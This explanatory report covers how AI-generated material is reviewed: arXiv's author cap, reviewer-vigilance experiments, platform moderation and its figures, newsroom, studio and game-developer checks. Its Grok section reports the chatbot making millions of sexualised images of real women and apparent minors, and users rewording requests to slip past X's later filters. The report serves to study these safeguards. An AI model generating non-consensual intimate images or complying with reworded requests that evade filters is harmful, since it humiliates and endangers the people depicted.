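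On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to be able to write papers only so fast, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded that pace. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation.

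Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer. The daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360, while monthly submissions had grown by almost 3% a month on average over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month isn't enough to rule out ordinary variation.

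The total can keep rising under a cap if more people submit papers, even if each submits only one. The cap also applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the policy ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers have for moderation. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. A cap stops a researcher's third paper of the month regardless of its quality, although it may encourage people to submit their best work first.

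### Improving the approver's odds

In earlier experiments reviewed by Becker and colleagues, forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. Planting test items among the real ones has worked better. Airports do this with software that inserts images of guns or explosives into baggage scans and tells screeners when they have spotted one.

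In one experiment, Becker and colleagues had students search 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. They then added 50 displays that each contained a target and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, without a significant increase in false alarms. In the eye-tracking experiment, adding such displays raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

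The planted items have to resemble the real targets. Students looking for both a T and an O got no better at finding one letter when the planted displays contained only the other. So planting nude pictures in an approver's queue would probably not help the approver catch misleading medical claims.

Reviewing planted items also takes the approver's time. The 50 extra displays raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue with almost no harmful items, a manager would have to plant a quarter of the items. A smaller share might still help, but these experiments don't show how small it could be.

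Epping and colleagues tested a related method with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Of the real cell images, 20% were cancerous. A third of the images people saw were test items with known answers, on which they received feedback. When 20% of the test items were also cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the real images. When half of the test items were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

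The researchers also had some participants give a probability instead of a yes or no. People tended to put the probability of a rare event too low, so the researchers corrected their answers with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where p is the original probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β come from the test items with known answers. With α and β both equal to 1, for example, a 35% probability becomes 59%, which turns a "probably not" into a "probably". With mostly harmless test items, the majority vote of nine people answering yes or no missed about 28% of cancerous cells. Averaging nine people's probabilities, with corrections to each person's answers and to the average, reduced this to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%.

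Evidence on using two readers is mixed. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. According to the paper, the two people in the study that found no reduction searched together, so they weren't independent.

The rule for combining their verdicts also has a large effect. Suppose two independent readers each miss 51.1% of harmful items. If either can block an item, together they miss 26%, but if both have to agree to block it, they miss 76%. As with automated checks, a second reader adds less if both tend to miss the same items.

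Paying reviewers specifically for catching rare problems may help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people got better at detecting rare targets when they were paid more for finding them. The bonus in the emissions experiment didn't work, but it rewarded overall accuracy, was only £0.75 and went only to the top 10%, so that result doesn't rule out a better-designed reward.

Requiring a reason for every approval could also help. Many forms ask for an explanation only when someone rejects an item, and the emissions experiment suggests that this extra work discourages people from rejecting. If approvals also needed a reason, approving would no longer be the easier choice. This is an inference, because Beck and colleagues tested the effect of having to correct a figure, not of having to justify accepting one.

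Having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation has more direct support. This reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). An approver could record a provisional verdict and the reason for it before seeing what the automated check found.

Showing approvers how an item was made would give them facts that the finished version doesn't show. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch AI errors. But more information isn't always better. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI, but reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For the car seat, a copy of the safety certificate with the age limit highlighted would let the approver find the problem in seconds. A log of every prompt and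 discarded picture would take much longer to read and might not contain the age limit.

Telling approvers only that AI made an item could distort their judgment. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments in which people judged identical texts more favourably when they were labelled as human-written, even when the label was wrong.

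## Content moderation on platforms

A social media platform receives far more posts than people could approve one by one, so most platforms publish first and review later. Moderation means deciding which posts stay up, how widely they spread and who may post. It covers AI-generated material along with everything else, and it combines a few quick checks at upload with much more review after publication.

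### From upload to appeal

An invented example shows the usual sequence of checks, though details differ between platforms. Someone uploads an AI-generated video in which a well-known banker appears to recommend a fraudulent investment. Software compares the file's hash with those of known illegal material and finds no match, because the video is new. Classifiers then estimate how likely the video is to break each of the platform's rules.

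If the estimate is high enough, the platform removes the video automatically. Otherwise, it may publish the video and ask a person to look at it. Suppose that a wrongful removal costs w, a human review costs c, and a harmful post does damage d while it waits for review. If p is the probability that the post is harmful, and reviewers always decide correctly, automatic removal is cheaper when

(1 − p) × w < c + p × d.

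If a wrongful removal costs $10, a review costs 50 cents and the wait does no damage, the platform should remove a post automatically only when the probability that it is harmful is above 95%. If a harmful post does $2 of damage while it waits, the threshold falls to about 79%. This is a reason to set lower thresholds for material that does damage quickly. The calculation assumes that the classifier's scores are true probabilities, which the platform can test by checking whether about 95% of the posts that score 0.95 are harmful.

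Posts that fall below the threshold but still look suspicious go into a queue for human reviewers. A platform can order the queue by severity and reach, for example with

priority = p × severity × expected further views.

If the banker video has a 40% chance of being fraudulent, a severity of 20 and 50,000 expected views, its priority is 400,000. A post that is 90% likely to be a minor insult, with a severity of 1 and 300 expected views, scores 270. The reviewer sees the video first, although the classifier gives it a lower probability. This ranking works badly for posts that hurt one person in front of a small audience, unless the severity score accounts for that harm.

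User reports add information that moderation software lacks. For example, a banker impersonated in a video knows that he never made it, and a viewer who lost money knows where the video's link led. But people also report posts simply because they dislike them, so someone still has to judge each report. If the platform removes the video, its author can appeal. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, also lets the person who reported a post challenge a decision to leave it up.

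None of these steps finds harmful posts that neither the software nor a user has flagged. To estimate how many there are, a platform can have people review a random sample of the posts that remain online. Suppose it has correctly removed 9,000 harmful posts, and reviewers find 10 more in a random sample of 100,000 from the 10 million still up. That suggests about 1,000 remain, so the system has removed about 90% of harmful posts (its recall). Because reviewers found only 10, the true figure could plausibly be from 83% to 95%, and it would be lower if they overlooked some harmful posts, as people often do when targets are rare.

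### Why most posts appear first

Holding every post for review would delay everyone to stop a small minority, and a reply that appears a day late is of little use in a conversation. US law also makes it fairly safe for platforms to publish posts before reviewing them. DiResta and Szóka (2026) explain in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that Section 230 gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post. They warn that heavy penalties for every missed item would push companies to remove lawful material too.

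Checking speech in advance also raises an objection of principle. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, distinguish prevention, which works as censorship, from punishment, which censures the speaker for something already said. Prevention can also make mistakes harder to notice. If a platform wrongly blocks a post at upload, only its author may ever know, whereas people who have read a post can object when it disappears.

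Some services accept the delay of reviewing content before publication. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, agreed to do this for all user uploads in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. According to DiResta and Szóka, it must verify that each person shown is an adult who consented to both the production and the publication. A viewer can wait for a pornographic video more easily than for a reply, and the harm from publishing one without consent is grave and hard to undo. Reviewers can't confirm consent by watching the video, so this late-stage review depends on evidence collected earlier.

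### Single decisions or the whole system

Moderators can do more than leave a post up or take it down. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, Grimmelmann (2015) describes four things they can do: exclude people, charge for access, organise content and influence a community's norms. They can do each before or after the fact, by hand or automatically. He contrasts Wikipedia, which had effective moderation, with a *Los Angeles Times* experiment that used the same technology. On a Friday in 2005, the newspaper invited readers to edit an editorial about the Iraq War on its website, and by Sunday vandals had overrun it with profanity and pornography.

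Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that most discussion of moderation focuses on decisions about individual posts. In the usual picture, a bureaucracy of moderators applies written rules to one post after another, much as courts apply laws to cases. Douek thinks this picture leads regulators to demand more rights for individual users, when they should examine the decisions a company makes before any particular case arises.

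A numerical example supports her view. Suppose a badly chosen threshold wrongly removes 50,000 posts a month, users appeal 2% of the removals, and every appeal succeeds. The platform restores 1,000 posts and leaves 49,000 down. Correcting the threshold would prevent all 50,000 errors.

European regulators already partly judge platforms by their moderation processes. On 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) criticised Meta's risk assessments for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, its detection of fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, and its tools for reporting them. The Commission did not assess whether Meta had decided correctly about any individual advertisement. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

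However, there is a strong case for individual review. A person whose post a platform wrongly removes gains nothing from a low average error rate, and an appeal may be the only way to get the post back. Appeals also help the company find its errors, because a wrongful removal that nobody contests looks the same as a correct one. In the example, the company would discover the bad threshold through the 1,000 successful appeals. A company that assesses its own system can also leave out the part that causes the harm. For example, Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed its chatbot Grok, while complaints from people Grok had undressed in images identified the problem within days.

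Platforms therefore need both approaches. Appeals and reports provide evidence about the system, but only changing the system can prevent the same error from recurring thousands of times. The legal scholar Daphne Keller (2022) doubts that any number of rules and procedures can make the governance of human behaviour fully predictable, which is a reason to let people challenge individual decisions even in a well-designed system.

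### What the published figures measure

The DSA requires large platforms to publish figures on removals, use of automation and complaints. Some platforms also estimate prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. Each figure measures something narrower than it may seem to.

The share of decisions made automatically depends heavily on what the platform counts. A platform that removes a million spam posts by software and 10,000 threats by hand can report that 99% of its removals were automatic, although people handled every threat. On X in 2024, software alone dealt with only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech, which could reflect weak classifiers, cautious thresholds or rules that need human judgment. Neither percentage measures how many harmful posts a platform missed.

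A reversal rate can be calculated as a share of appealed decisions or of all removals. If a platform removes 100,000 posts, receives 5,000 appeals and restores 1,500 posts, it has reversed 30% of the appealed decisions but 1.5% of all removals. The real error rate is probably somewhere between the two, because many people with good grounds never appeal, and the people who do appeal are likely to have stronger cases than average. To measure the error rate properly, the platform would have to re-examine a random sample of its removals.

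In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). These targets measure speed, which is easier to measure than accuracy, but they still allow long delays. If the fastest 85% of reviews took ten hours on average, the rest could take more than four days each and X would still meet its average. X's first quarterly report showed that it had met the targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

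Prevalence comes closest to measuring the harmful content that moderation misses, because it is estimated from a random sample rather than from content already caught. Platforms usually sample views, so posts seen more often count for more. The estimates are imprecise for rare harms. Overall prevalence can also be low even when a small group of people suffers a great deal of harm. For example, sexual images of a few thousand women would barely change the average for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

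### How Grok flooded X with sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), built the chatbot Grok. Grok has its own account on X, where anyone can address it in a reply. In December 2025, the company made image generation and editing available to all users, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread. The woman would receive a notification each time.

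Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made a separate estimate, and the French non-profit AI Forensics published an earlier analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026).

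| Estimate by | Period of the sample | Images examined | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

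The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and none of the three involved checking whether the person was real or had consented, so they are not counts of non-consensual images, although many of the requests were clearly about strangers. A researcher cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour during one day in early January, broadly consistent with Conger and colleagues' estimate.

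CCDH also found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, and extrapolated that there were more than 23,000 among 4.6 million images in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen it. A manual check of Bouchaud's mostly earlier sample found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. That rate is about a third of CCDH's, but the two used different definitions.

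About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, an average of just over two each. Fewer than a third had a profile picture that showed a face, and about 83% of those users appeared to be men. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Common words in the requests included "put", "remove" and "bikini", and the ones Bouchaud quotes are direct instructions that took no technical skill, although Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" for the problem.

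*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January, Grok's account had posted about "lapses in safeguards" that it was "urgently fixing". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its maker is doing, and most of the content was still online when Bouchaud checked on 2 January. On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. In Grimmelmann's terms, X had charged for access, but paying users could still make the same images as before.

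The following week, X said it would stop anyone from using the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The News International reported in October that a Reuters investigation had found Grok still generating sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects hadn't consented.

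### Which check could have stopped it

X's rules already banned non-consensual intimate images, and the company belonged to StopNCII, a scheme that blocks known images by matching their hashes. Neither measure helped much, because hash matching could not recognise a picture that Grok had just made, and removing a picture after a report came too late for a woman whose followers had already seen it.

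A prompt-layer check could have stopped many of the requests, because users stated openly what they wanted. Grok also carried out open requests for extremist pictures, such as one to replace a Nazi flag with an ISIS flag, and Bouchaud took this as a sign of "insufficient input filtering". For the undressing requests, the check would have needed to examine the photograph as well as the words, since "put her in a bikini" is harmless when it refers to a cartoon character. Users could also have reworded their requests to get the same result, as the leotards suggest.

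X could also tell whose photograph a user wanted to alter, which most image generators cannot. In 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, the user was replying to someone else's post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests, but it suggests a simple rule under which Grok would refuse to edit a person's photograph unless the request came from the account that posted it. Someone could get around this by saving the picture and posting it again, but the rule would still have made it harder to harass a woman directly under her own post.

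An output-layer check on each picture would probably have caught more harmful images than any other check. Conger and colleagues identified the images afterwards with two AI models, and X could have run similar models before Grok posted anything. False alarms would have been a smaller problem than usual because harmful images were common. If 41% of pictures were sexualised and a check had 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, about 93% of the pictures it flagged would be sexualised. The check couldn't have detected who had consented, so X would have had to block some pictures that people wanted of themselves.

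Even human review was less impractical than it sounds. At ten seconds each, the 311,762 images from the nine days before the surge would have kept about 12 people busy for eight hours a day. The 4.4 million that followed would have needed about 170. People would not have accepted long waits for their pictures, but X could have discovered the problem by reviewing a sample. One reviewer looking at 400 random images would have found more than 160 sexualised pictures of women in little over an hour. The company could then have switched the feature off while it built better safeguards. DiResta and Szóka point out that Google did this when its Gemini model produced historically absurd pictures of Nazis.

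X's later restrictions are the best evidence that earlier checks would have worked, at least partly. The number of images fell once X limited access, and requests for bikini images mostly failed once it restricted the images Grok's account would generate. X could have made both changes before the launch. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

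In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI. Virginia alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users, as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim. SpaceXSI says it acted promptly against "bad actors" who misused the tool, and that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok.

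### Regulators move towards earlier checks

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and several other countries opened investigations. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and began a formal investigation a week later. It could examine how X assessed and limited the spread of the images, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with one another on the service or if they are pornographic (Ofcom, 2026). A separate British law made it illegal from 6 February to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

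By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The case was still open, and X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform and whether it submitted the required report beforehand. American federal law focuses on what happens after publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove reported intimate images and identical copies, but DiResta and Szóka note that it doesn't require Grok to stop users from uploading the same photograph and altering it again.

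An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 puts the duty on the maker of the AI system. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell systems that are designed for this purpose or that lack reasonable safety measures against it. Suitable measures include safer prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

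The AI Act ban may not cover everything Grok posted. Its wording, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini may show neither, even if the person who requested it meant to humiliate her.

Enforcement is also only beginning. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. In her view, the DSA already required X to assess Grok's risks, and the Commission's case against the company remained unresolved more than ten months after it opened.

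## Newsrooms, studios and game makers

Newspapers, film studios and game developers handle far fewer items than a social media platform, and they can usually check them before publication. Newsrooms do most of their checking on the finished draft. Film and advertising companies also require approval before expensive work starts. Game developers can test what they make before release, but some games now generate content while people play, and nobody can review that content before players see it.

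### Three newsroom mistakes

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, lists dozens of cases where news organisations' use of AI went wrong. The list covers only mistakes that somebody noticed, so it can't show how common such mistakes are, but many entries identify the step that failed.

On 14 April 2026, the *New York Times* quoted Canada's opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had left his party "turncoats", but he had never said it. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) reports the newspaper's explanation that its reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations from it. The words the reporter used were the AI's summary of Poilievre's views.

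The newspaper did not properly check the quotation against the recording. Its policy requires editors to review work that involves AI, but reading the draft carefully wouldn't have been enough, because an invented quotation looks the same on the page as a real one. A reader found the error the next day by looking through Poilievre's speeches, and asked the reporter about it on the social network Bluesky. The reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly, and the correction appeared only on 1 May, 17 days after publication. The false quotation had also run in print, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

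A week before the Poilievre article, a non-profit news site in Mississippi published an opinion column by an author who had used AI and a false identity. Kevin Edwards, who edits the opinion section, explained in the Mississippi Free Press that the column hadn't seemed unusual. He became suspicious only when the author sent an invoice under a different name. He found that the author's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. Another editor had already caught the same person before publishing anything.

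In this case, the newsroom hadn't checked who the author was, and the payment process exposed the problem by accident. Similarly, *Wired* removed an article by "Margaux Blanchard" in 2025 after an odd request for payment. The magazine admitted that it hadn't given the article the full fact-check and senior edit that new contributors' work should generally get. A newsroom could ask for payment details before commissioning an article, but this wouldn't expose an impostor who doesn't want money. The *Ottawa Citizen* ran three unpaid opinion pieces by "Daniel Robson", who it now believes doesn't exist.

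The third mistake began outside the newsroom. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement they had bought from a supplier, King Features. Its reading list credited real novelists with books they hadn't written. More than half of the listed books didn't exist, as Fortune (2025) reported. A freelance writer had used AI and not checked the results. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the Sun-Times' owner explains that nobody there reviewed the supplement because they assumed the supplier had an editorial process. Social media and 404 Media's reporting exposed the fake books, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

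Other editors have relied on checks that nobody had made. The *Port St Joe Star*, a Florida weekly, published a column from the Iranian influence campaign that OpenAI exposed in October. Its publisher didn't verify the author because the column came from a think tank that regularly supplied articles. The Canadian magazine *Policy Options* accepted an article by Robson because other publications had already run his work. Its editor later called this a "trust cascade". If five publications each rely on the one before, a fake that gets past the first will get past all five.

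### Why fluent drafts are harder to edit

In *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, Andrew draws on her experience managing writers for the Chrome web browser to describe how problems in drafts have become harder for editors to spot. Her team turns experts' drafts into technical documentation. The drafts often needed heavy editing, but she could generally trust their technical content, and plagiarism or weak expertise was obvious. Now she sees polished drafts that contain errors, sometimes because an AI tool changed the code or the meaning while improving the prose.

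A hypothetical example shows how much harder it is for an editor to find errors when clumsy writing no longer signals them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. Before AI polishing, 60 of those 100 looked clumsy, as did 135 of the 900 sound drafts. An editor who fact-checked only the clumsy drafts would check 195 and find 60 of the errors. Now suppose AI polishing leaves only 10% of drafts looking clumsy, whether or not they contain errors. The editor would then check 100 drafts and find 10 errors. To find 60, the editor would have to check about 600.

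Andrew reaches a similar conclusion. Her writers must now check whether software has the functions a draft describes, so they need more expertise and time. This is one manager's account, with no figures on how often errors occur.

Editing can also remove warning signs. In June 2026, *Science* published an article by someone posing as the British journalist Caroline Williams. The real Williams has seen the original draft and calls it "dry, clunky and badly written", but several rounds of editing made it publishable. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, the editors and interviewees had contact with the impostor only by email. *Science* discovered the deception three months later, when an editor saw Williams's public warnings. The magazine has found no specific errors in the article, although two of the quotations in it had appeared in other writers' work.

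Some newsrooms have responded by adding checks earlier in the process. After one of its reporters published AI-fabricated quotations, the technology site Ars Technica barred staff from using AI to extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source. The rule applies during research, while the reporter still has the source open. The *Ottawa Citizen* now requires new opinion writers to meet a journalist in person and pose for a photograph.

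A check that a dishonest writer can pass without effort is unlikely to work. The science magazine *Undark* made freelancers tick a box to confirm that they had read its ban on AI-written pitches, but the pitches kept coming. A meeting is much harder to fake, but requiring one also excludes honest writers. The *Citizen* considers only writers who live in Ottawa or often spend time there. The features editor of *Nature* told Columbia Journalism Review that he now has to mistrust every newcomer.

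### Approval before the work begins

Film producers can make some of these checks before anyone creates the material. Netflix published rules on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025, as reported in Kidscreen's *Netflix publishes a policy for GenAI in content production* (2025). Partners must declare any use they intend to make of the technology. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists five conditions that they should check first:

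- The output doesn't copy or infringe protected work.
- The tool doesn't store the production's data or train on it.
- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and won't appear in the final product.
- The tool doesn't create or replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

A partner who can't confirm all five must ask Netflix before going ahead. Some uses always need written approval, such as generating a main character or an important setting, or putting personal data or unreleased Netflix material into a tool. Partners also have to flag early any generated material that will appear on screen, even in the background. Generated material can still reach the finished production. A month before the rules came out, Netflix revealed that its series *The Eternaut* included some.

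These questions suit an early check because nobody can answer them by watching the film. Viewers can't tell whether an actor consented to a digital copy, or whether the tool kept a copy of an unreleased script. However, the system depends on partners declaring what they do, and approval given in advance can't cover unexpected output from the tool.

British television advertising has a check for each of these problems. For the car seat, Clearcast could ask for the safety certificate with the age limit when it checks the script before filming. When it views the finished commercial, it would see that "a baby in the seat" in the script had become a newborn on screen.

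AI makes late corrections to a commercial cheaper, which weakens one reason for checking the script early, but the advertiser still has to supply evidence for the commercial's claims.

### Games that keep generating

Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, treats AI content generated during a game's production differently from content generated during play. The first kind includes a portrait that is the same for every player, and the second includes dialogue that a language model writes anew for each player.

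Developers who want to sell a game on Steam must complete a survey, and Valve's staff compare the answers with the game and its store page. Valve's *Content Survey* distinguishes pre-generated content, which is made with AI tools during development, from live-generated content, which is made with AI tools while the game is running. Valve reviews pre-generated content before release in the same way as other content. Live-generated content must follow the same rules, and the developer must also describe the guardrails that prevent the AI from generating illegal content.

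A reviewer who talks to the character is unlikely to find rare failures. If one line in 10,000 breaks the rules, a reviewer who reads 300 lines has about a 3% chance of seeing one. Players who generate five million lines a day would see about 500. The developer therefore needs checks that run during play, such as a prompt-layer check on what players type and an output-layer check on each reply. In its survey, Valve asks developers to describe their guardrails, but a description is weaker evidence than test results would be.

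Valve doesn't allow games to generate adult-only sexual content during play. It considers the risk too great, because this could prevent the company from enforcing legal limits and meeting customers' expectations.

Valve has also narrowed what developers need to disclose. GosuGamers quotes the revised form, which covers AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound and translations. The form no longer focuses on efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools. Valve's documentation still lists code as an example of pre-generated content, so it isn't entirely clear whether developers must disclose AI-written code.

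### Placeholders that reached players

Developers often put rough pictures or text into an unfinished game and replace them later. In 2025, players found AI-generated placeholders in two released games. The placeholders did no serious harm, but the studios had meant to remove them before release.

Push Square's *'Sure, Here's a Revised Version of the Text'* (2025) describes a background text in *The Alters*, a game by the Polish studio 11 bit, that began with a chatbot's reply. According to the studio's statement, covered in TheSixthAxis' *11 bit Studios releases statement over use of AI in The Alters*, a graphic designer had used the text as temporary filler and the studio failed to replace it.

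The studio also deliberately used AI translations in the same game. Gamepressure's *The Alters developers admit to undisclosed use of generative AI* reports that the studio had added some licensed films late in development and ran out of time to use its regular translators. The translations were about 0.3% of the game's text. PC Gamer's *'Spitting in the face of your international audience'* reports that the studio hadn't disclosed either use of AI on Steam. A list of AI-made assets would have helped the studio find the forgotten placeholder, but it would only have helped with disclosing the translations, because the studio had already decided to use them.

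Players noticed odd textures in *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall, within days of the game's release in April 2025. Sandfall replaced them within five days and said that its quality assurance had overlooked them, according to heise online's *Clair Obscur*. In December, the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from the game. The organisers said that a Sandfall representative had agreed that the studio had used no generative AI in development, according to GamesRadar+. Without a record of what each artist had used, a representative could wrongly agree to this in good faith, although it's not known whether that happened here.

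Players noticed these assets because they looked wrong. A more convincing placeholder might have stayed in either game permanently. News publishers have made similar mistakes. Bristol Live, a British local news brand, left a chatbot's offer to write more headlines at the end of a Facebook post. These mistakes are easy to find, but they provide little information about AI material that blends in.

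People can't reliably recognise AI-generated pictures, so a studio needs to record each asset's origin when someone makes it. The record could include the tool, the date, the person, any source material and whether the asset is temporary. The software that assembles the game could then block a release version while any temporary asset remains. Copies and edited versions need to keep the record too, or a cropped picture could end up without one.

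Suppose a nearly finished game has 20,000 assets, and 200 of them are AI placeholders. If testers missed 30% of the placeholders, as people did with equally rare targets in the 2005 search experiment, 60 would reach players. If the artists had correctly labelled 95% of the placeholders when they made them, a search for the label would miss only 10. Netflix needs a similar record to enforce its condition that generated material be temporary.

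Marks added by AI companies can help fill gaps. EU law now requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output detectable, for example with an invisible watermark. But a watermark shows only that AI made something, not whether the studio meant to keep it. Watermarks also work poorly on short texts. The EU's code of practice treats about 200 tokens as the current minimum for even basic reliability, and the text on a background sign in a game is often shorter.

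### When AI-written news needs a label

The EU also requires organisations to disclose the use of AI when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Article 50(4) of the AI Act exempts them if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption covers only text, so a realistic AI-generated video of a real politician needs a label even if an editor has checked it.

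The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies with generative AI systems already on the market got until 2 December to meet the separate duty to mark their output, but publishers got no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly. It includes an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel. The rule generally doesn't cover advertising text unless the text makes claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. An AI-written caption such as "Safe from the very first ride" could therefore need a label if nobody reviewed it properly.

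The Commission also requires that reviewers have relevant knowledge, and they must deliberately examine the substance of the text and check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval isn't enough. Any substantial change that AI makes after the editor has signed off cancels the exception.

That last condition addresses the risk that AI tools will change more than their users intend. In 2025, the Norwegian newspaper *Smaalenenes Avis* used AI to remove a red tint from a photograph of two politicians, and the tool also altered their faces. A tool that shortens an approved article could likewise turn "may cause cancer" into "causes cancer".

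### A review or a signature

The version of the code of practice that the European Commission (2026) published in June requires much less evidence than the guidelines might suggest. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. Broadcasters and newspapers that already follow recognised editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other publishers must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but they don't have to record individual reviews.

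A publisher could therefore have complete paperwork even if its editors approved articles without reading them. Two other newsroom cases show that a byline or a statement of review doesn't prove that anyone reviewed an article. In September 2026, the American news site Cleveland.com put a reporter's name on an article she had neither written nor read, which it later called an error. The Belgian publisher of *Elle* added a notice to its AI-generated articles saying that the editorial team had reviewed them, although an executive had said they were not editorially reviewed. The notice was false unless staff reviewed the articles later.

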